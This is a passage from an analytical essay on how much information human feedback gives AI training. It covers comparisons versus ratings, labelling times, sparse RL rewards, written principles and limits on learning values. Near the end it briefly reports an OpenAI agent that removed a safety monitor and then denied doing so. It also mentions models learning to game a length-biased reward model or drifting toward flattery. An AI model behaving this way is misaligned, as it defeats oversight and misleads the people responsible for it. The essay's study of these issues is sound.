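Even a true and complete reason can be misread. A customer who asks for the cheap JetBlue flight may like JetBlue, or may be using the name only to identify the flight. After six remarks, Lin and colleagues' model led a version that ignored the flights by about 2 percentage points, and this lead grew to 6 when they left out the rounds in which the model had misidentified the flight. Learners can also apply a remark too widely, for example by making every answer shorter after a complaint that one email was too long. *More Than a Score* mentions a method that tries to prevent this by limiting how much a remark changes the model's behaviour in unrelated situations.

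A rater who sees the next attempt can often correct a misreading of their feedback. In the robot game, Sumers and colleagues trained the same programs with live teachers and with recorded messages from earlier games. Scores rose faster over the ten rounds with live teachers, who could respond to the program's latest mistakes.

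## Information per question and per minute

A written remark can carry more information than a rating or a choice, but it takes longer to give, so a fair comparison of these formats has to include time as well as bits.

### Scores against comparisons

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, describe seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to one of two versions of a task. In one version, workers gave a number for every item, such as the age of the person in a photograph. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the higher number.

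The researchers then turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two successive items a worker had scored higher. Ties counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had known right answers. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so their error is how often workers disagreed with each other. The table gives the revised figures that Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016) published in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. The times are medians for a whole task.

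| What workers judged | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
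| Taglines for a product | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks and more accurate in six. The 2014 version reported results that favored comparing more strongly. In that version, scoring distances had an error of 46% and took 305 seconds, and comparing did slightly better than scoring on taglines.

A direct comparison of two items can be more accurate than the difference between their scores. The data-processing inequality would rule this out only if people compared items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting, since working out which score is higher can't add information. The lower error rates for comparisons suggest that people make a fresh judgment instead.

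A choice between two circles carried 0.67 bits about which was bigger, while the order of two scores carried 0.34. In the five tasks with right answers, comparing supplied two to four times as many bits per minute about the order as scoring did, assuming both versions put the same number of pairs in order. This calculation leaves out the information scores give about how far apart two items are, which a single comparison can't provide.

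The difference in time per answer may also be small. If each of the ten photographs appeared in only one pair, workers made five choices at about 6 seconds each, compared with ten estimates at 7 seconds each.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the values of d items from n answers, spread evenly over the items or pairs. A score equals the item's true value plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ_c. The average squared error per item is then

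dσ_c² / n.

For comparisons, Shah and colleagues used Thurstone's model, with σ as the standard deviation of the error in the perceived difference. They proved that, in the worst case, the best method's average squared error lies between

b₁dσ² / n and b₂dσ² / n,

where b₁ and b₂ depend on σ and the range of the true values, but not on d or n. Both formats therefore improve at the same rate as answers accumulate, and the noise determines which is better. Their practical advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers, estimate the noise in each, and use comparisons if their noise is low enough.

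The theorem gives little help in deciding what counts as low enough. If the true values lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 1, the constants in the 2014 paper are roughly 0.00002 and 10,000, so the guarantee leaves almost every realistic case undecided. For many items of nearly equal value, a standard large-sample approximation gives a more useful boundary. The error from comparisons is then about πdσ²/(4n), which is lower than the error from scores when σ² is less than 1.27σ_c². If a comparison takes t₁ seconds and a score takes t₂, comparisons give the more accurate estimates for the same working time when

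σ²t₁ < 1.27σ_c²t₂.

If a comparison merely combined the errors of two separate scores, σ² would be 2σ_c², and a comparison would have to take less than 64% as long as a score to provide more information per minute. Comparisons provide less information when the items are far apart in value, because the answers are easy to predict.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each format recovers the true values by repeatedly drawing five workers at random from each group and combining their answers. Comparisons gave a lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and notes (0.444 against 0.508), but a slightly higher one for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350).

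They put the items in a better order in all three tasks, but the result for distances is doubtful. The order from scores had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. That fits the original error of 46%, whereas the revised error of 20% should give a correlation of about 0.6.

The error also depends on which pairs raters compare. With d items and n comparisons, the total squared error grows as d²/n when raters compare every item with every other, or one item with all the rest. If they compare each item only with the next one in a chain, it grows at least as fast as d³/n, because errors build up along the chain. In RLHF, most prompts have a single pair of outputs and no comparison links the outputs for different prompts, so the reward model has to relate them by generalising.

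### Counting the reading time

Workers need only a glance to compare two circles, but raters have to read two answers before they can choose between them. If a judgment carries I bits and the times are in seconds, the rate is

bits per minute = 60 × I / (reading time + answering time).

If a rater reads for 60 seconds and then makes a choice in 3 seconds, the InstructGPT labellers' 0.36 bits per choice works out to 0.34 bits per minute. If the rater also gives five ratings at 5 seconds each, adding 1.2 bits, the total is 1.56 bits in 88 seconds, or about 1.1 bits per minute. These are assumed figures, and the sum also assumes that the ratings don't repeat information from the choice.

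The example shows why it is efficient to ask extra questions about the same text. An extra question raises the rate whenever it carries more bits per second than the average so far, so after the choice, a 5-second question needs to add only 0.03 bits to be worth asking. Cutting the choice from 3 seconds to 1 would raise the rate by only 3%.

### Measured labelling times

Published times for choosing between two AI outputs vary widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators judged pairs of chat answers from the dataset by Bai and colleagues, taking just under a minute per choice on average, with a median of about 48 seconds. Earlier agreement figures for that dataset convert to 0.13 to 0.20 bits per choice, or 0.14 to 0.21 bits per minute at the average time. At the $15 an hour that *Artificial Hivemind* paid its annotators, one bit would cost between $1.20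 and $1.80.

After making their choices, the annotators watched replays of their sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. This took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per pair, enough time for about five more choices. An explanation would have to add between 0.6 and 1.1 bits to match the rate of the choices alone. He and colleagues gave language models up to eight of a person's earlier judgments, some with explanations, and asked them to predict the person's other choices. Accuracy was up to 9.9 percentage points higher than without examples, and the explanations helped most. But part of the gain came from the choices in the examples, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations were worth the time.

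The researchers also recorded how annotators moved through the interface. This took the annotators no extra time, but adding the records often made the predictions worse, perhaps because the learner couldn't interpret them.

Marking faults during the task seems to take much less time than explaining them afterwards. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed people comparing long answers based on a source document. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds per pair. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons and could add comments, a pair took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. They marked about ten passages per pair, so each passage added roughly 3.5 seconds. Presumably they would have noticed many of the faults while reading anyway.

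Agreement on the better answer was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to about 0.37 bits per choice, or 0.05 bits per minute. The extra 36 seconds need to yield only 0.03 bits to match that rate, but we don't know how many they yielded. Annotators rarely marked exactly the same passages, but nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so this doesn't mean that they disagreed.

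The marks did seem to help in training. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained a model to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons, this model scored 169 Elo points above one trained on the plain choices, which means it should win about 73% of the time, though the uncertainty is large (95% range: 51% to 81%). None of the models in the comparison learned from rewrites made without the annotators' marks, so some of the benefit may have come from the rewriting itself.

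Scoring can take much longer than comparing when the rubric has many criteria. For the legal benchmark *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. For each legal task, a lawyer either compared all three pairs of documents or scored each document against a detailed rubric. The median time was 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score.

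The comparisons agreed with the intended order 66.9% of the time and the rubric scores 54.2%, which works out to 0.084 bits per pair for comparisons and 0.005 for scores. Three comparisons cover the same three pairs as three scores, so the rates are about 0.04 bits per minute for comparisons and 0.001 for scores. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, so even with comparisons, one bit about the intended order cost roughly $50 to $380.

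The rubrics didn't separate the documents well. On individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between quality levels were ties. A rubric still records which criteria a document meets, but this calculation doesn't count that information. It may also overstate the information in comparisons, because better documents were usually longer. After reversing which document was longer in 300 pairs, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the preference for better documents was associated with length. If all of that was bias, a comparison carried only about 0.01 bits beyond what a word count could provide. But a thorough legal analysis often has to be long, so some of the association is probably legitimate.

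Simpler tasks show how much reading time matters. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, a 2026 study of paintings, a comparison took 10.7 seconds, 39% of the 27.3 seconds needed for a rating. Under the rule above, comparisons would then give more information per minute even if each had the combined noise of two ratings. However, each group had only seven participants, and the researchers had to exclude one who compared and two who rated. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found only a slight difference in time, because a rating took about 10 seconds and much of that was spent reading the caption. In that study, ratings would give more information per minute if each comparison had the combined noise of two ratings.

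Showing more outputs at once can also save time, up to a point. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators spent less time per translation when they saw two translations together instead of one, but showing three or four saved no further time per translation. Three gave the best balance of time and consistency.

### Combining formats

A developer can collect both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that learns from both. The model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral value, and it learns where that neutral point lies. Both kinds of answer then provide information about the same values.

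In tests of the model on simulated answers about 100 items, mixing ratings and comparisons brought no benefit when each used the same amount of the budget and the program picked items at random. Mixing helped when getting the best items right mattered most and the program collected ratings first, then mostly asked for comparisons among the items that had scored well. In one such simulation, the accuracy measure rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

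Those simulations assumed that a comparison takes three or eight times as much effort as a rating, but people judging paintings and legal documents took less than half as long to compare as to rate. Quicker comparisons would weaken the case for starting with ratings. The simulated raters could also give any number of independent ratings of the same item, which real people can't do. Fageot and colleagues point out that for long texts and videos, most of the effort goes into reading or watching the material. A rater who has already read two answers can rate both and compare them with little more effort than one judgment takes.

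Asking how strongly someone prefers an output also takes little extra time. *Artificial Hivemind* collected strong and weak preferences as well as ratings from 1 to 5. By the earlier Gaussian estimate, a finely graded preference could carry up to 0.78 bits, compared with 0.40 for a plain choice. If reading takes 60 seconds, as before, and grading takes 2 seconds longer than choosing, the rate could rise from 0.38 to as much as 0.72 bits per minute.

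### How fast people handle information in general

Even 1.1 bits per minute is very slow compared with other human activities. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes this measure as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. For example, a skilled typist copying a text types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English carries roughly 1 bit per character, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

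Perception without much movement gives similar figures. In one record attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, so the competitor took in 11.8 bits per second. Ten bits per second is only a rough typical value. The estimates that Zheng and Meister collected include about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech.

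The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and that including them would make the total far higher. He accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, the kind relevant to rating.

*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower estimate, an average of 3.45 bits per second. Cognitive control is the ability to select the information that matters for a goal and resolve conflicts within it. Thirty people saw one, three or five arrows for 0.25 to 2 seconds and reported which way most of them pointed. The researchers estimated capacity by fitting a model in which people keep checking small groups of arrows until all the arrows in a group point the same way, and guess if time runs out.

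These bits differ from the ones used so far. Wu and colleagues took the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrows a person could check per second, so 3.45 corresponds to about 11 arrows. With a true rate of information, the total would double over two seconds. Here, the person would check 22 arrows instead of 11, but the logarithm would rise only from 3.45 to 4.45. Each answer, left or right, could carry at most 1 bit. The researchers caution that their result comes from one visual task and doesn't directly apply to other kinds of information.

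The choice in the example above transmits 0.006 bits per second, less than a thousandth of the typist's rate. The rate is low partly because the rater spends most of the time reading rather than clicking. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with a mouse transmitted about 5 to 6 bits per second. At the rates above, a rater reads 1,700 to 2,700 bits of text per minute, but the learner already has that text, so only the judgment is new. The format limits the judgment to 1 bit, and disagreement between raters removes more than half of that.

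A rater could also type a comment containing 600 bits in a minute, but most of those bits would specify the wording rather than the rater's values. The typist's rate measures how fast people can do a task with a known right answer. It is a generous upper limit on how fast a rater could express values, but nobody seems to have measured how close people can get to it.

### The formats side by side

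The table below combines the times in this section with the yields from earlier sections. It gives rates only for choices, because no other format yet has both figures for similar material. Most ranges come from different raters judging different outputs, so a higher figure in one row doesn't prove that its format is better.

| Format | Maximum bits | Measured bits | Measured time | Bits per minute | Main source of error |
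|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | 1 | 0.08–0.49 | 57 s (chat), 1.9 min (legal documents), 7 min (long answers) | 0.14–0.21 (chat), 0.04 (legal documents), 0.05 (long answers) | Close pairs and overlooked faults |
| One rating of overall quality, five grades | 2.3 | 0.40–0.57 | No figure for AI answers; 10 s (captions), 27 s (paintings) | No figure | Raters' differing standards |
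| Five ratings, five grades each | 11.6 | 1.2–1.4 (estimate) | No figure; 4.7 min for a legal rubric | No figure | Halo effect and overlapping qualities |
| Ranking of four outputs, no ties | 4.6 | No figure | No figure | No figure | One misjudged output affects several pairs |
| Written or spoken remark | No fixed maximum | No figure per remark; 6–7 for a series of remarks about assigned preferences | 4.6–5.1 min (spoken explanation after a choice) | No figure | Reasons that are wrong, missing or misread |

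## How many bits values need and how many reach the model

Suppose a developer collects 50,000 pairwise choices to train a reward model. If raters agree as often as InstructGPT's labellers did, each choice carries 0.36 bits, so the dataset carries at most about 18,000 bits, or 2.3 kilobytes. The rates for other kinds of output range from 0.13 to 0.49 bits per choice, which gives totals of 6,500 to 24,500 bits. At just under a minute per choice, the work takes about 800 hours. By Shannon's estimates, 2,500 to 5,500 words of English text contain 18,000 bits.

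The total is a maximum, because a choice adds little information if earlier choices already made it predictable. Whether it is enough depends on how much the learner still has to find out.

### How long a description of values has to be

Suppose the learner gives the right value function a probability p before it sees any judgments. Identifying that function then takes

log₂(1/p) bits.

This is also the function's description length in an efficient code, which gives shorter descriptions to more likely possibilities. If the learner starts with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely value functions, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the learner needs 100 bits to identify the right one. At 0.36 bits per choice, that takes at least 278 choices. The dataset of 50,000 choices carries up to 18,000 bits, or 180 times as much as the learner needs.

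The learner rarely has to identify one exact function. Value functions that lead to the same behaviour in every situation that matters are interchangeable, so p can be the combined probability of all the functions that would work. For the earlier rater with eleven considerations, finding the complete order of priorities takes 25.3 bits, or at least 71 choices, while finding only the top three takes at least 28 choices.

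Specifying values can also take more bits than human choices supply. Suppose a value function is a weighted sum of 1,000 qualities and the learner starts with no information about the weights. Setting each weight to one of eight levels takes 3,000 bits, and setting it to one of 1,024 levels takes 10,000. With 10,000 qualities, the finer setting takes 100,000 bits, more than five times what the 50,000 choices carry.

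These figures are minimums for an ideal learner that asks ideal questions. They also assume the learner starts with no information about the values, which isn't true of a language model.

### What a pretrained model already knows

Language models learn from text full of people praising, complaining, apologising and arguing about what is fair. The text supports assigning "people prefer true answers to false ones" a much higher probability than the reverse. If the acceptable value functions together have a probability of 1/8, the model needs only 3 bits, which take at least nine choices to supply. Nobody has measured this probability for a real model and real human values, so we can't say how close developers are to this case.

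In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. Without examples or stated principles, the judges already agreed strongly with the human majority. The researchers then had GPT-4o write a short list of principles to explain 65 of the human choices, and gave it to the judges. Agreement on new pairs stayed about the same, because the list gave the judges little new information.

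They also reversed every label, so that the correct choice was always the answer most people had rejected. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With principles drawn from 65 reversed choices, which hold at most 65 bits, it agreed with 66%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles.

For a learner that already knows the usual preferences, the reversed ones have a very short description, "do the opposite". Reversing every choice GPT-4o made without principles would have matched 73% of the labels, more than GPT-4o matched with principles. Increasing the number of training pairs from 65 to 324 didn't close the gap, as agreement was 61%. So a model may be unlikely to find or follow even a short description if it contradicts what the model has learned to expect.

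### Starting out confident and wrong

A learner that is confident in the wrong value function can need more evidence than an ignorant one. An ignorant learner that considers 1,024 value functions equally likely needs 10 bits to identify the right one, which takes at least 28 choices. A second learner that considers the same functions, but puts almost all its probability on a wrong one and only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the right one, needs 100 bits.

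Each surprising answer tells the confident learner more than 0.36 bits, which makes up for part of the difference. Suppose it asks only questions on which its favourite and the right function predict opposite answers. If raters choose in line with the right function with probability q, each answer shifts the odds toward that function by an average of

(2q − 1) log₂(q/(1 − q)) bits.

This is about 1.6 bits at the InstructGPT labellers' rate, where q is 0.84. The learner still needs about 62 choices before it considers the two functions equally likely, more than twice the minimum the ignorant learner needs to find the answer.

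A learner that picks questions for their expected information will skip any whose answers it already predicts with confidence. If those predictions are wrong, it misses the answers that would correct it. A learner that gives zero probability to the function that correctly describes people's values can never learn that function, however many choices people make.

### Human bits and training episodes

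A developer can train a language model on millions of outputs that no person has judged, because the reward model scores them. Suppose a run has a million episodes, each made up of one output and its score, and each score conveys 1 bit. The language model could then learn up to a million bits about the reward model, but no more than 18,000 bits about the raters' values from their 50,000 choices. That limit follows from the data-processing inequality and leaves out any information about those values that both models already had from pretraining. The rest of what the language model learns comes from the reward model's pretraining and mistakes.

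Scoring another output therefore reuses the human bits without adding any. This reuse is valuable because one choice about a misleading summary can affect how the model writes thousands of others. But if the raters' choices never showed how they weigh honesty against tact, longer training can't supply that information. Raters can supply it by making new choices, especially about outputs that the model has only recently begun to produce.

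### How little a pass-or-fail reward conveys

Researchers have argued at length about how much a model can learn from one episode, mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer checks the answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of existing text. It estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model receives at most 1 bit, for whether its answer was right, and it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, or a million on tasks that take a person more than an hour.

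The essay checks the figure for pretraining by dividing GPT-4's estimated size, 3 × 10¹³ bits of parameters, by its estimated 10¹³ tokens of training text. The result is again 3 bits per token, but this assumes that every bit of the parameters can store information. Earlier research has found that networks store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4's trillion or so parameters would hold about 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times as much as 1 bit per 10,000 tokens.

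A reward carries still less when the model almost always fails. When the model succeeds half the time, the reward provides 1 bit, the same as seeing the right answer would. If the model is right once in 100,000 attempts, the right answer provides 16.6 bits and the reward only 0.00018 bits on average. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model already gets right some of the time, and pretraining usually gets it to that point.

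Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* concludes from these small numbers that training a small set of parameters can be enough. LoRA freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a few additional ones, called an adapter. The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the model received at most 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary adapter has 3 million parameters and can store around 6 million bits, almost 20 times as much. In the lab's experiments, training adapters of this size worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters.

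The argument has a short proof. In the usual training method, each update to the model is

G = S × A.

S is a direction of change that depends on the attempt, and A measures how much better or worse the reward was than average. S may contain billions of numbers, but the model's own attempt determines all of them, so only A adds information about what the reward favours. The information that G carries about the reward function is therefore at most the entropy of A, however large the model is.

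Even 320,000 bits is an overestimate if each problem has one right answer, because 32 attempts can then show only which of up to 32 different answers was right, or that none was. These 33 outcomes carry at most 5.04 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits for all 10,000 problems.

The success of small adapters fits this account but doesn't prove it, because a small change might suffice for other reasons. Thinking Machines Lab's experiments with supervised training, in which a model imitates written answers, make the account more convincing, because small adapters fell behind once the dataset became too large for them to store. The lab also notes that 1 bit per episode isn't a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning. A method that also learned to predict its observations could get more out of each episode, and scoring the intermediate steps of an attempt would also raise the limit.

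### Why few bits may be enough

Reinforcement learning improves models a great deal, and quickly, even though rewards carry so little information. One explanation is that its few bits concern the right objective. A pass-or-fail reward is only about whether the attempt succeeded, while most of the bits in pretraining are about details such as which of two equally good words an author happened to use.

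*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how training might take advantage of this. When a model attempts a problem many times, whatever helps it succeed correlates with the reward, while accidental features of its attempts cancel out. A written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to learn them all.

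They tested the idea by reducing the adapter to 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. With reinforcement learning, this adapter brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Imitation with an adapter of the same size reached 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because the imitated solutions weren't the model's own, which may affect learning in other ways.

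The size of the gain is also unclear, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88% in another, where they rely on an earlier evaluation. Their results on a wider range of mathematics are more informative. Across six benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

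The 208 bits measure what remained at the end of training, not how much information went into it. The model made 90,000 attempts at the school problems and received a verdict on each. The adapter also works only with a model that already has most of the necessary skill. The researchers suggest that training may mainly have changed the model's style, for instance by making its solutions longer. The Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance.

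Both sides of this dispute can be right, because a reward carries few bits, but a strong pretrained model may need only a few to improve at one kind of task. The Oxford Martin essay itself acknowledges that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment seldom is. It suggests that models trained with sparse rewards will improve on the tasks developers train them for and much less on others.

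The argument from the right objective is weaker for human values. When a computer checks a sum, every bit of the reward concerns what the developer wants, but a reward model only estimates what raters want. If the reward model gives higher scores for length instead of quality, its scores separate signal from noise just as cleanly, and the language model efficiently learns to write longer answers.

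### How short a sufficient program can be

Researchers have also measured how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model, whatever the training method. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T,

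where the program may use a pretrained model with parameters θ. The hypothesis in the title is that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training merely brings it out. In these terms, access to the pretrained model turns many complex tasks into simple ones.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers built their programs from prompts, training examples and adapters. They used the pretrained model to compress the prompts and examples, so text that the model could already predict took few bits.

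A 4,358-bit program brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on the same school mathematics problems. None of the three pretrained models had scored above 30% on its own. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score on a standard measure from 22.6 to 34.4. About 12,000 pairwise choices at the InstructGPT rate would carry as many bits as the mathematics program, though not necessarily the same information.

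Following instructions took more bits. The models scored best with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, over 500 times what 50,000 choices carry. This is an upper limit, because a shorter program may work as well. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for a value function, which would require a test of whether a model had got someone's values right.

The same work illustrates the difference between having knowledge and using it. One pretrained model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After its developers trained it further to answer questions, extra programs longer than 10,000 bits made hardly any difference, partly because that training included the test's practice problems. A pretrained model may similarly know what people value and still need many more bits before it reliably acts on that knowledge.

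A small number of training examples can contain many bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 1,000 examples can turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well. At roughly 1 bit per character, a thousand 200-word answers contain about 1.1 million bits, some 60 times as many as the 50,000 choices contain. Most of those bits are about subject matter and wording, and the model may need very few of them. Morris and colleagues mention a result in which reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem improved a model. The answer to one problem can't contain a general method for solving others, so the method must have been in the model already.

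### Values as a list of principles

Written principles, such as the lists in the AlpacaEval experiment, can also make a specification small. In a larger study, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) extracted up to 30 principles from each of three datasets of human preferences and had language models use them to predict people's choices on new pairs. On average across six setups with different models, the predictions matched 64.5% of the choices. A method that rewrote or discarded weak principles raised this to 65.5%. By the earlier formula, these accuracies amount to only 0.06 to 0.07 bits per choice. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the human choices, which no principles could predict.

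Much of the decision also depended on whoever applied the principles. A majority vote among the principles agreed with a model's weighing of them on 73% of pairs, and rewriting the principles raised that to 78%. Two different models applying the same principle to the same pair favoured the same answer 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model.

A list such as "be accurate, be brief, be kind" doesn't specify what to do when brevity makes an answer less accurate. A list of eleven principles with no order of priority leaves 25.3 bits unspecified if every order is equally likely, and the model has to supply those bits from its training. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should evaluate a list of principles together with the procedure that applies it.

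Developers can also start from a written set of principles. In constitutional AI, as Findeis and colleagues describe it, a language model uses these principles to give the feedback that trains another model. This can produce a million labels with little human time. But a document of 3,000 words contains at most about 21,000 bits by Shannon's upper estimate, and many of those bits concern its phrasing. The labels can't contain more information than the document does about what its writers want, apart from what the judging model already knew.

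The AI judge's prior knowledge may be substantial, so AI feedback can still teach the trained model a great deal. The judge interprets "avoid harm" using what it has learned from many discussions of what counts as harm. If that differs from what the people who wrote the instruction meant, all one million labels will contain the same misunderstanding.

### Judgment where instructions run out

OpenAI now openly relies on its models' understanding of human values as well as on a written document. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human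 values so that they can decide well when no instruction covers the case, but that they must still follow what people intend and accept human oversight.

The names of five values identify very little by themselves. They work as a specification only if the model already gives a high probability to roughly the right idea of care or harm, and the rest of the document narrows that idea down. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Model Spec also explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules, leaving models to adapt to each person's preferences. This moves part of the specification from the document to the conversation, where a user can provide information that no general text could contain.

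A model that infers preferences from context may infer that people want flattery or agreement. The Spec's default of approaching questions objectively is meant to limit this risk. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version with the old one. He calls most of the line edits improvements but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Such an example carries few bits, like a comparison whose outcome the learner can already predict. An example in which honesty and care call for different answers would give the model much more information about which of them OpenAI puts first.

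A clear document also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and is exploring new training methods to teach them its values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week earlier the company had described how one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Honesty is one of the five values, so a longer description of what OpenAI wants would probably not have prevented the denial.

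## Whether human judgment sets a ceiling

Raters supply information slowly, and some of it is wrong. Several researchers argue that this creates a throughput ceiling, a limit on how precisely developers can specify values. Collecting more labels overcomes some weaknesses of human judgment but not others. Averaging removes independent mistakes, and a developer can make up for slow raters by hiring more of them or waiting longer. But if the answers leave something out, or most raters err in the same direction, more answers of the same kind will have the same fault.

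Averaging can make even very noisy judgments reliable. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses five-point ratings of how safe places looked in photographs. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138, or 0.11 bits. The most-rated photographs had about 64 ratings each. Reversing the earlier formula for averaged ratings gives the average of those 64 a reliability of 0.91, or 1.7 bits.

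The slowness of human judgment is mainly a matter of cost. In an earlier example, finely setting the weights of 10,000 qualities took 100,000 bits. At 0.36 bits and just under a minute per choice, that requires at least 278,000 choices and about 4,400 hours, or about $66,000 at $15 an hour. One rater would need more than two years of full-time work, but a hundred raters could finish in 44 hours each. Splitting the work this way makes sense only if the raters share the same value function.

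### An error floor from a single answer

The most explicit argument for a ceiling is Cao's, in *The Alignment Bottleneck*. It rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to mistakes. Suppose the right value function is equally likely to be any of M candidates, and a learner has to name it after receiving I bits. The learner starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty and has log₂ M − I left. We can put an upper limit on what is left by imagining that someone corrects the learner's guess. Telling the learner whether the guess was right takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, which happens with probability P, naming the right candidate takes at most another log₂ M bits. So

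log₂ M − I ≤ 1 + P log₂ M,

which rearranges to

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

Cao replaces I with the capacity of the rater's judgment and multiplies the result by the smallest loss a wrong guess can cause. With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), a capacity of 2.5 bits and a loss of 1 for any wrong guess, the floor is 1 − 3.5/20, or 0.825. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound".

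But ten independent judgments of the same value function can carry up to 25 bits. Putting 25 in place of 2.5 makes the right-hand side negative, so the floor vanishes. Eight judgments would be enough, as would 53 choices at the InstructGPT labellers' 0.36 bits per choice. The theorem then no longer rules out the learner finding the right function, though that isn't guaranteed, because the questions also have to be well chosen.

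The two results differ because each training label in Cao's model is about a different, freshly drawn target. After training, the learner has to guess another new target from one answer about it. The learner can use the training labels to learn how to interpret answers, but they carry no information about the new target. The floor is independent of the number of labels only because the learner never gets a second answer about the same target.

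That model suits an assistant that gets one piece of feedback from a new user, but not a developer who collects 50,000 choices to learn one value function. The claim that more labels can't help therefore fails in the case where people would most like to apply it.

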